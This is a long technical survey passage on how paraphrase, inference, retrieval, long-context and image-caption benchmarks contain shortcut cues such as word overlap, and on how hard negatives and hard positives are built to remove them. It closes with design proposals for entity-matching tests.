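"Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" have the same words but different meanings. A program that detects paraphrases has to distinguish them, much as a matcher has to distinguish two people with the same name. In ordinary paraphrase data, sentences that share their words usually mean the same thing, so a program can use word overlap as a shortcut and score well without using word order.

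Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) use the flights as their first example in *PAWS*. They examined Quora Question Pairs, a collection of about 400,000 question pairs from the website Quora. Most of its non-paraphrases are related questions with different wording. Only about 1,000 pairs consist of the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) report in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* that the average Jaccard overlap across the whole collection is 0.51 for paraphrases and 0.34 for other pairs.

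For sentence pairs, a bag-of-words encoder is the equivalent of a names-only baseline. It uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words but not the order of the whole sentence. On Quora's own test, it is 83.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% for BERT.

### Making pairs with the same words

Zhang and colleagues used two methods to build PAWS. The first swaps words within a real sentence. A program labels each word with its part of speech and marks names of people, places and organisations. It then rebuilds the sentence from left to right with the same words, putting each one only where a word of the same type stood. In the flights example, "New York" and "Florida" can switch places because both are locations. A language model scores how natural the new sentences are, and the program keeps the best one if it scores almost as well as the original. Only about 3% of the source sentences produced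 a usable swap.

Swapping mostly changes the meaning, so it produces too few paraphrases. For sentences from Wikipedia, the researchers added back-translation, in which a program translates a sentence into German and back into English. They kept results that shared nearly all their words with the original and favoured those that changed the order. People judged 95% of these pairs to be paraphrases.

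Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four agreed. They then combined the two methods. If a swapped sentence differs in meaning from the original but a back-translated one does not, the swapped and back-translated sentences form a new non-paraphrase pair. Every pair in the main Wikipedia set therefore includes a back-translated sentence, so signs of translation are less likely to reveal the label.

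PAWS has 108,463 pairs, of which 12,665 come from Quora and the rest from Wikipedia. About 31% of the Quora pairs and 44% of the 65,401 pairs in the main Wikipedia set are paraphrases. The remaining 30,397 Wikipedia pairs come from word swapping alone and serve only as extra training data.

### Which models learned from PAWS

The table gives accuracy in percent. The first two columns show models trained only on the ordinary Quora data, and the third shows the same models trained on that data plus about 12,000 PAWS pairs. The last column shows models trained on the Wikipedia pairs. The last two rows are estimates based on the share of paraphrases in each set.

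| Model | Quora | PAWS Quora | PAWS Quora, with PAWS training | PAWS Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 | 55.8 |
| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 | 71.1 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 | 67.2 |
| DecAtt | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 | 57.1 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 | 88.6 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 | 90.4 |
| Accept every pair | | 31 | 31 | 44 |
| Reject every pair | | 69 | 69 | 56 |

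An accuracy below 40% is roughly what a model gets by calling every pair a paraphrase. Moving the threshold would not have solved BERT's problem, because its scores hardly separated the two classes. The area under its precision-recall curve was 35%, barely above the 31% that random scores would give.

With PAWS training, BERT and DIIN did well, and BERT's accuracy on the ordinary Quora test stayed at 90.5%. The bag-of-words model learned almost nothing because its representations of two sentences with the same words are nearly identical.

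DecAtt, which compares the words of two sentences but ignores their order, failed less obviously. Its 67.4% accuracy on the Quora pairs is slightly lower than rejecting every pair would score, though it looks like a large gain, and on Wikipedia it barely beats that rule. When the researchers gave DecAtt word vectors from a BiLSTM, a network that reads a sentence in order, its accuracy on Wikipedia rose from 57.1% to 68.6%.

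The gains could partly come from patterns specific to the PAWS pairs rather than from a general ability to use word order. Zhang and colleagues checked this by training DIIN on the Quora part of PAWS and testing it on the Wikipedia part. The area under its precision-recall curve rose from 46% without PAWS training to 70.5%, compared with 92.9% after training on Wikipedia pairs. Some of what it learned therefore carried over to another kind of text, but much did not.

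About 8% of the training pairs are two identical sentences, which the researchers kept on purpose. Without them, the model would give identical sentences a low similarity score as a side effect of training.

### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found a similar shortcut in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). They proposed three rules that a model might learn in place of the task:

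| Rule | The model accepts a hypothesis if | Example of a wrong inference |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | all its words are in the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so the doctor paid the actor |
| Subsequence | it is an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced", so the actor danced |
| Constituent | it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so the artist slept |

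Training on MNLI, a standard set of 392,702 examples, does little to discourage these rules. The overlap rule gives the right answer in 2,158 examples and fails in only 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle about half the exceptions with a second crude rule about negation.

HANS, the test that McCoy and colleagues built, has 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. All three rules give the answer yes for every pair they cover, but yes is correct for only half of them. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of four models trained on MNLI. The last three columns cover only pairs where the rule is wrong.

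| Model | MNLI | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecAtt | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Where the rules gave the right answer, all four models were at least 93% accurate. They were evidently saying yes to nearly everything.

BERT misjudged every pair in which the hypothesis only swaps the subject and object of the premise, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Yet other research had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the failure is mostly due to MNLI, from which the model did not learn to use that ability for inference.

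The test is harder than MNLI for people too. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample, and three linguistically trained annotators averaged 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on both kinds of pair, so the overlap rules do not explain their mistakes.

Adding 30,000 similar examples to the training data raised BERT's score on HANS to nearly 100%. DecAtt still scored 26% on the misleading overlap pairs, for the same reason as on PAWS. McCoy and colleagues then withheld some templates from training to test whether models had merely learned the templates. BERT handled several of the withheld ones well. But when the researchers withheld passive sentences with the answer yes and kept those with the answer no, BERT got every withheld passive wrong, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means no.

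### Using the exceptions already in the data

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues improved BERT on both tests without adding any of their examples to the training data. They first trained a small bag-of-words model and recorded the training examples that it never learned, or learned and later got wrong. Many of these contradict the usual link between word overlap and meaning. In the Quora data, average overlap in this group was slightly higher for non-paraphrases than for paraphrases. The researchers then trained BERT on the full data, followed by further training on this group alone.

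After a second round of training on the exceptions in ordinary data, BERT's accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.5% on HANS and from 34.5% to 48.8% on PAWS, while its accuracy on the ordinary tests fell by one to two points. A second round on the same number of random examples raised the HANS score to only 63.6%. Even the improved PAWS score is lower than a model would get by rejecting every pair. The exceptions therefore help, but there are too few of them to solve the problem.

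Both tests are now mainly of historical interest. BERT and the older networks in these tables are far weaker than current language models, so their scores don't predict how a current model would do. The same shortcut has lasted longer in document search systems.

### Retrievers that prefer the wrong document

Dense retrievers, such as DPR, rank documents by comparing their vectors with the query's. Assistants that answer questions from a document collection often use one to choose which documents the language model reads. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested which features of a document, other than containing the answer, raise its score.

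The researchers started from Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked facts and the sentences that support them. They used templates to turn each fact into a question, such as when a certain person was born. Each test had 250 questions, and for each question they made two versions of a document that differed in one respect. In the four tests below, both versions contain the answer.

| Feature | Version with the feature | Comparison version |
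|---|---|---|
| Literal match | spells the name as the question does ("Seyhun") | uses another form ("Houshang Seyhoun") |
| Position | answer comes first | answer comes last |
| Brevity | answer sentence alone | answer sentence followed by other text |
| Repetition | two more sentences name the subject | two more sentences do not |

The retrievers tended to score the version with the feature higher. When the feature was a literal match with a short name in the question, the average difference was about 0.9 standard deviations for Contriever trained on search data, a widely used retriever, and about 1.1 for Dragon+. These figures are the published t-statistics, 14.37 and 16.62, divided by the square root of 250.

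A fifth test compared a document containing the answer with one that named the subject but omitted the answer. The two Dragon retrievers gave the clearest advantage to the document with the answer. The original Contriever, which was trained without labelled queries, on average scored the document without the answer higher.

Fayyaz and colleagues then combined several features that work against choosing the right document. The wrong document repeats the subject's name twice and adds one sentence that mentions the subject but doesn't answer the question. The right document has the answer sentence in the middle, with the same four unrelated sentences from another article before and after it. For example, the wrong document about the game *Assassin's Creed Unity* mentions its mixed reviews, while the right one names its publisher in the middle of a text about a town in Nigeria.

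All eight retrievers nearly always chose the wrong document, though random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The original Contriever chose the right one for 0.4% of the questions and Dragon+ for 1.2%. The best results were 7.6% for ColBERTv2, which compares individual words' vectors instead of one vector per document, and 8.0% for ReasonIR-8B, a much larger model.

These percentages do not estimate how often retrievers fail in ordinary use, since few real documents look like either of these. There is also some reason for a vector of the whole document to represent the right one as a text about Nigeria. But the test shows that surface features can affect a retriever's ranking more than the presence of an answer, and someone could exploit this. When the researchers added a false answer to the wrong document, every retriever they tested ranked it above the right document every time. Language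 models given this document answered less accurately than with no document, a drop the researchers put at 34%. With the right document, GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly.

### Questions that share no words with the answer

A language model with a long context can read all the documents instead of relying on a retriever. In the usual test of this ability, the model answers a question about one sentence, the "needle", hidden in a long irrelevant text. In many versions, the question repeats words from the needle, so a model can find the sentence by matching those words.

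Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, removed this help by using needles that share almost no words with the questions, and a model needs some general knowledge to connect the two. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, give an example based on the test. In the needle, a character called Stuart remarks that he has been vegan for years, and the question is which character can't eat brandade. To answer, a model has to know that brandade contains fish.

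Modarressi and colleagues tested 13 models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage accuracy of one of these models and four from later papers. Short texts have at most about 1,000 tokens, except for the two Qwen models, whose shortest texts had 4,000. The Claude results come from Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues (2025), in *Tagging-Augmented Generation*, and the Qwen results from *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026).

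| Model | Short texts | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 69.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 94.7 | 45.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.2 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.6 | 4.0 |

Length alone doesn't explain these drops. On QA-1, a question-answering task whose designers did not remove shared words, Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, and Qwen3-4B from 85.2% to 75.4%. The two tasks also differ in other ways, such as the general knowledge they require. Modarressi and colleagues made a more direct comparison by putting literal matches back into their own test, and scores rose.

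Some newer models perform much better. Banerjee and colleagues extended the test to a million characters, roughly 250,000 tokens, and had models cite the lines that supported their answers. One version added a second sentence stating the connecting fact, which for the example above would presumably be that brandade contains fish. The table shows how often each model cited each sentence, in percent.

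| Model | Main sentence | Connecting fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5 | 95.1 | 98.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 20.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6 | 21.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1 | 29.4 |

These are citation rates, so they can't be compared with the accuracies in the earlier table. A model may also leave out the connecting fact because its training data already covered what brandade contains. Still, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 found the main sentence almost every time, although it shares no words with the question. Rates varied widely among the other models, some of which are also recent, which suggests that newer models don't automatically have this ability.

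Using a retriever doesn't avoid the problem. Banerjee and colleagues ranked every line of the text by its similarity to the question and counted how much text a model would have to read to be sure of getting the needle, the sentence that held the answer. For questions of the brandade type, this was 1,900 characters out of 10,000 and more than 202,000 out of a million, so about a fifth of the text could outrank the needle at both lengths.

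### Removing a cue and opposing it

NoLiMa removes a cue from the right answer, while the retriever test gives the wrong document more of the cue than the right one. A simple model shows why these changes can give different results. Suppose a system adds w to the score of any item that has the cue, such as a shared name or shared words. Let d be how much higher the right item scores than a wrong one on all other evidence.

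| Right item has the cue | Wrong item has the cue | The right item scores higher if |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | d > −w |
| no | no | d > 0 |
| yes | yes | d > 0 |
| no | yes | d > w |

Suppose w is 0.5 and d is 0.2. The right item leads by 0.7 in the first row and by 0.2 in the second and third, but trails by 0.3 in the last. This system can pick the right item without help from the cue, but not when the cue favors the wrong item.

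The first row describes a test with random negatives. Hard-positive tests in entity alignment, which keep matches with dissimilar names, belong mostly to the second row. These tests measure whether a system can find the right item when the cue is missing. Like any ranking test, they get harder as the number of wrong items grows, which may partly explain why NoLiMa scores fall as the text gets longer.

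The third row includes PAWS, most same-name pairs in the new alignment tests, and caption tests in which the wrong caption reuses the right one's words. In a ranking, a cue that both items have cancels out. In a yes/no test, the extra w can lift negatives above the threshold if the evaluator set that threshold on data where only positives have the cue.

Modarressi and colleagues also tested the change in the last row, adding a sentence to the text that contained a key word from the question but did not answer it. They measured the effect by a model's effective length, the longest text at which it keeps at least 85% of its score on short texts. GPT-4o's effective length fell from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. It could therefore handle a text of 8,000 tokens when the answer shared no key words with the question, but not when another sentence contained one.

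The same distinction appears between random and selected wrong passages. In *UNREAL*, Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026) cut NoLiMa texts into chunks of about 140 tokens and gave a language model the chunk with the answer plus a varying number of others, either random or selected by a retriever for the question. Retrieved chunks lowered accuracy more than the same number of random ones, and the difference grew with the number added. The right chunk was always present, so the result can't be due to the retriever missing it.

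A retriever also selects chunks that are close to the question in meaning, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of shared words. It does show that a test padded with random text is easier than the conditions in which many models work, where a retriever has already chosen the most distracting passages. Retrieval can still improve accuracy despite these distractors. At 128,000 tokens, the Nvidia model Nemotron-3-Nano answered 1.0% of NoLiMa questions correctly from the full text and 24.8% from the chunks that UNREAL selected. As Kinderman and colleagues let UNREAL select more chunks, accuracy rose at first, then fell as the harm from additional distractors outweighed the better chance of including the answer.

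## Hard negatives that bring shortcuts of their own

Hard negatives can remove one shortcut and add another, because benchmark builders usually make or select them differently from the positives. In ARO, a test in which a model has to pick the true description of an image, one false caption is "The grass is eating the horse." It uses the same words as the true caption in a different order, so counting shared words doesn't help, but anyone can reject it without seeing the image.

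### False captions that read oddly

ARO swaps or shuffles the words of a true caption. CREPE, a similar test, replaces words, swaps them or inserts a negation, and VL-CheckList replaces words. These tests use fixed rules that ignore meaning, which produces captions such as "Empty zebras" and "There is a words".

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SUGARCREPE*, gave the captions to two models that never saw the images. One, Vera, estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other checks grammar. The researchers counted each model's highest-scoring caption as its choice and compared the results with those of 17 versions of CLIP, a neural network that scores how well a caption fits an image. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the ten tasks.

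| Task | Plausibility only | Grammar only | Best CLIP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREPE, swapped words | 70.8 | 50.9 | 32.7 |
| CREPE, negation | 66.2 | 9.8 | 31.3 |
| ARO, attributes | 82.6 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| ARO, word order | 59.8 | 74.3 | 44.9 |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 85.7 | 68.5 | 77.0 |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 82.5 | 58.0 | 87.9 |

A text-only model beat every version of CLIP on nine of the ten tasks. Some tasks have several false captions per image, so scores can be far below 50%.

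### The repair and what it missed

Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement, SugarCrepe. To make false captions that were fluent and sensible, they had ChatGPT replace, swap or add something in true ones. People then removed captions that still fitted the image, as can happen when "child" is changed to "girl".

The last step used Vera and the grammar model as filters. For each example, the researchers calculated how much higher each model scored the true caption than the false one. They placed the examples on a grid by these two differences and kept equal numbers from each cell and its mirror image. Each example in which the two models favour the true caption is now matched by another in which they favour the false one by about as much.

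Both models score 49% to 50% on the 7,512 remaining examples. The filter guarantees this result, so it is not evidence of how other text-only models would score. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that other cues may remain.

*A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) found several such shortcuts. The table shows accuracy in percent for three of SugarCrepe's seven types of false caption and the average over all seven.

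| Model | Sees the image | Added object | Replaced object | Swapped objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | yes | 77.2 | 90.9 | 61.4 | 72.9 |
| LLaMA, probability of whole caption | no | 92.0 | 46.3 | 68.7 | 70.9 |
| LLaMA, probability per token | no | 16.3 | 43.2 | 65.9 | 52.5 |
| Text model trained on captions | no | 98.1 | 71.1 | 72.4 | 82.3 |

Adding an object makes a caption longer, and longer texts have lower total probability, so a language model that picks the more probable caption is right 92% of the time on this type of negative. Dividing by length removes that cue but creates the opposite one. The true caption then scores higher only 16.3% of the time, so always choosing the lower-scoring caption would be about 84% accurate.

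The model in the last row learned from a large collection of web captions and then from COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's true captions. It already averaged 78.8% before the COCO training, so familiarity with COCO's style explains only a small part of its success.

Filtering with one model didn't protect the test even against closely related models. The grammar checker, a small network called DistilBERT trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable, averaged 52.7% in Udandarao and colleagues' run. Two versions of DistilBERT trained to recognise paraphrases averaged 67.8% and 68.5%.

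These results don't show that CLIP relies on text cues, and its 90.9% on replaced objects is well above any text-only score. But a new model could improve on CLIP's average by nearly ten points without processing images any better.

### Training on hard negatives

The cues also exaggerated the benefit of training on hard negatives. Hsieh and colleagues trained CLIP further on COCO captions, with and without one kind of rule-made false caption, and tested the resulting models on similar false captions and on SugarCrepe. Each cell shows accuracy without hard negatives in training, followed by accuracy with them.

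| False captions in training | Rule-made test, same kind | SugarCrepe, closest kind |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | 77.1 → 94.5 | 84.8 → 88.3 |
| Swapped words | 68.8 → 94.5 | 70.8 → 76.2 |
| Negation | 61.2 → 99.5 | 85.6 → 85.8 |

In the negation data, a model can get nearly everything right by rejecting any caption with "no" or "not". This rule gives it almost no advantage on SugarCrepe, which has no such captions. Training on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share words, carried over better to other text.

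*CompoSET* (2026) reports that training on altered captions did not help models reject altered images. All 22 CLIP-like models in its evaluation scored at or below chance, though the strongest general vision-language models did better.

### Rejecting captions that are still true

If every altered caption in training is false, a model may learn to reject any altered caption. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) tests this with hard positives, which are altered captions that keep their meaning. For "cutting board next to pan", the false version replaces "next to" with "far from", and the hard positive replaces it with "near". The researchers made 27,443 hard positives by replacing words and 28,748 by swapping phrases.

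They tested CLIP and seven versions that other researchers had trained on hard negatives, including SVLC and DAC-LLM. They also trained their own versions. The table gives the results for replaced words in percent.

| Model | Original beats false caption | Original and hard positive both beat it | Only one of them beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| SVLC | 76.6 | 44.5 | 39.9 |
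| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 |
| Own version, hard negatives only | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 |
| Own version, hard positives only | 58.5 | 49.8 | 15.8 |
| Own version, both | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 |
| Random scores | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| People | 97 | 97 | 0 |

Kamath and colleagues emphasise the drop from the first column to the second, which is 38.7 points for DAC-LLM. Part of any such drop comes from the stricter requirement, since random scores also lose 16.7 points. The direction of the errors is better evidence that DAC-LLM strongly favours the original wording. Of its 40.1 points of mixed results, 38.7 came from accepting the original caption and rejecting the hard positive, and only 1.4 from the reverse. CLIP's mixed results split much more evenly, at about 15 to 8. Odd synonyms, such as "chestnut grass" for "brown grass", may have contributed to DAC-LLM's errors.

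The seven models show no such preference on the swapped phrases. Their average drop there was 12.5 points, close to CLIP's 10.9, and their mixed results split about evenly. A hard positive like "the open door and the crouched cat" reads like an ordinary caption, so nothing marks it as altered.

To reduce this problem, Kamath and colleagues had a language model write a hard positive for each of 591,753 COCO captions and trained CLIP on these together with hard negatives. Compared with training on hard negatives alone, this raised the share of images for which the model scored both true captions above the false one from 55.7% to 58.0%, but lowered accuracy on the original captions from 73.9% to 69.0%. Training on hard positives alone taught the model the opposite error, that alterations never matter, and left its accuracy on the original captions below CLIP's. Training on both therefore helps,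 but the model is still far from human accuracy.

### The reversed name cue in DW-HN29K

In DW-HN29K, the same-name test for DBpedia and Wikidata, differing names are a cue of this kind, because 2,653 matches but only 139 non-matches have them. A matcher that accepts every pair with differing names is right for 95% of the pairs it accepts and finds 18% of all matches, without using any facts. Differing names are about 19 times as common among matches as among non-matches, whereas in ordinary data they are far more common among non-matches.

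On its own, this rule has an F1 of only 0.30, because it misses the other 82% of matches. But its accuracy on the whole test is 58.9%, compared with 50.5% for rejecting every pair, and a matcher could combine the rule with other evidence. DY-HN27K has no such cue, because all its names are identical.

HELEA's published score probably depends little on this cue. Jang and colleagues drew both the training matches and the non-matches from same-name pairs, so HELEA's encoder had little chance to learn that differing names mean a match. The full system also scored just as well with names hidden. The risk is greater for future systems trained or tuned on part of DW-HN29K.

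Builders could remove the cue by dropping every pair with differing names, but the test would then lose matches like *Romeo and Juliet* and *Romeo e Giulietta*. They could instead add about 3,100 non-matches with differing names, which would bring the name overlap rate to 82% for both matches and non-matches. The names in the added pairs would have to be about as similar as those in the matches, or a matcher could separate the two groups by how much the names differ.

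### Negatives from a single graph

DW-HN29K may also have a format cue. Each positive joins a DBpedia node to a Wikidata node, but the same-name groups that supply the negatives also contain pairs of nodes from one graph. If many test negatives are same-graph pairs, a matcher could reject them because both records use the same format, such as the same relation labels. The early version of CORPFAM had a similar fault, which let a model use missing addresses to tell non-matches from matches.

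Neither the paper nor the README in Jang and colleagues' code repository describes the make-up of the 15,000 test negatives. It is worth checking because nearly all the negatives in the training data pair two nodes from the same graph. The test negatives could still be different, because the test pairs were removed from the training data and many of those pairs may have joined nodes from two graphs.

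A classifier or language model that reads both records could use a format cue. A matcher that measures similarity might do worse because of it, since a shared format makes two different entities look more alike. Counting the source graphs of each test pair would show whether the cue exists.

### Negatives with the wrong label

Selecting negatives for similarity also raises the share that are mislabelled. Suppose one in a million random "non-matches" is really a match that nobody recorded. If identical names are 80,000 times as common among matches as among non-matches, about 7% of the negatives selected for identical names would be real matches.

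Jang and colleagues describe their tests as quality-controlled, but they list only automatic controls, such as discarding entities without usable facts, and report no human audit of the labels. HELEA's precision and recall imply that it accepts about 390 of the 15,000 negatives in DW-HN29K, or 2.6%. If a few percent of the negatives are mislabelled, many of these apparent false merges could be correct, and there are few enough for an annotator to check them all.

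Some caption tests report audits. In *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026), people answered a sample of about 1% of the questions and were right 93% to 94% of the time. The other 6% to 7% could be their mistakes or errors in the labels, so small differences between models that score above that level are hard to interpret.

Chatterjee (2026), in *Entities as Retrieval Signals*, reports a different problem with negatives. The task is to find entities whose presence suggests that a document is relevant to a query. For the query "Black Bear Attacks", one such entity is Parks Highway, a road known for bear sightings. In the training data, an entity is a positive if it appears only in relevant documents and a negative if it appears only in irrelevant ones. Chatterjee found that 48.5% of the hard negatives were relevant to other queries, compared with 84.2% of random negatives.

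Chatterjee calls such negatives contaminated, but the 48.5% figure is not an error rate, because an entity can be useful for one query and useless for another, just as the record of the 1968 film matches one query and is a correct non-match for the play. By Chatterjee's measure, the hard negatives were also less contaminated than the random ones.

The frequency of the hard negatives is a possible cue. The median hard negative appears in seven documents, compared with 27 for positives and 69 for all negatives. Chatterjee warns that a ranker could learn to rank entities by rarity instead of usefulness.

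### Checks for new cues

A partial-input baseline receives only part of what the task requires, like the text models that were given no images. Besides a names-only baseline, builders of matching tests could run one that receives only the format of the two records and another that receives only one record from each pair. The single-record baseline would show, for example, whether the negatives contain more obscure entities than the positives. If a baseline scores higher than always giving the same answer would, its partial input contains a cue to the correct answer.

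SugarCrepe used existing text models, which could reveal only the cues those models already responded to. Training a text model on the test's own data can uncover other cues. *HNC* (2026), which introduces another set of captions, trained BERT on the captions alone after each revision of its method. With looser rules for choosing plausible replacements, BERT's accuracy was about 66%, which showed that those rules mattered.

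Builders can also use the same process to make positives and negatives. In *Auto-Comp* (2026), a program writes the true captions and swaps their parts to make false ones of the same length and structure. Udandarao and colleagues likewise recommend taking both kinds of caption from one source. They also recommend scoring several images and captions together, as in Winoground, a hand-made test of 400 examples.

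Each Winoground example has two images and two captions, and each caption is true of one image and false of the other. A model that ignores the images picks the same caption for both, so it can't match both correctly.

The same design would work for matching. Suppose two graphs each contain the play and the 1968 film, all under the name *Romeo and Juliet*. They give four pairs:

| Record in first graph | Record in second graph | Match |
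|---|---|---|
| play | play | yes |
| film | film | yes |
| play | film | no |
| film | play | no |

In each group of four pairs, all the names are identical, every pair joins the same two graphs, and each record appears in one match and one non-match. A matcher that uses only the names, only the graphs' formats or only one record of each pair gets exactly two of the four right. It scores zero if the test counts a group as correct only when all four answers are right.

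A second group could use *Romeo e Giulietta* for both records in the second graph. It would add matches with differing names and an equal number of non-matches, so a difference in names would not show whether a pair matches. The main drawback of this design is that both namesakes have to be in both graphs, which rules out many obscure entities.
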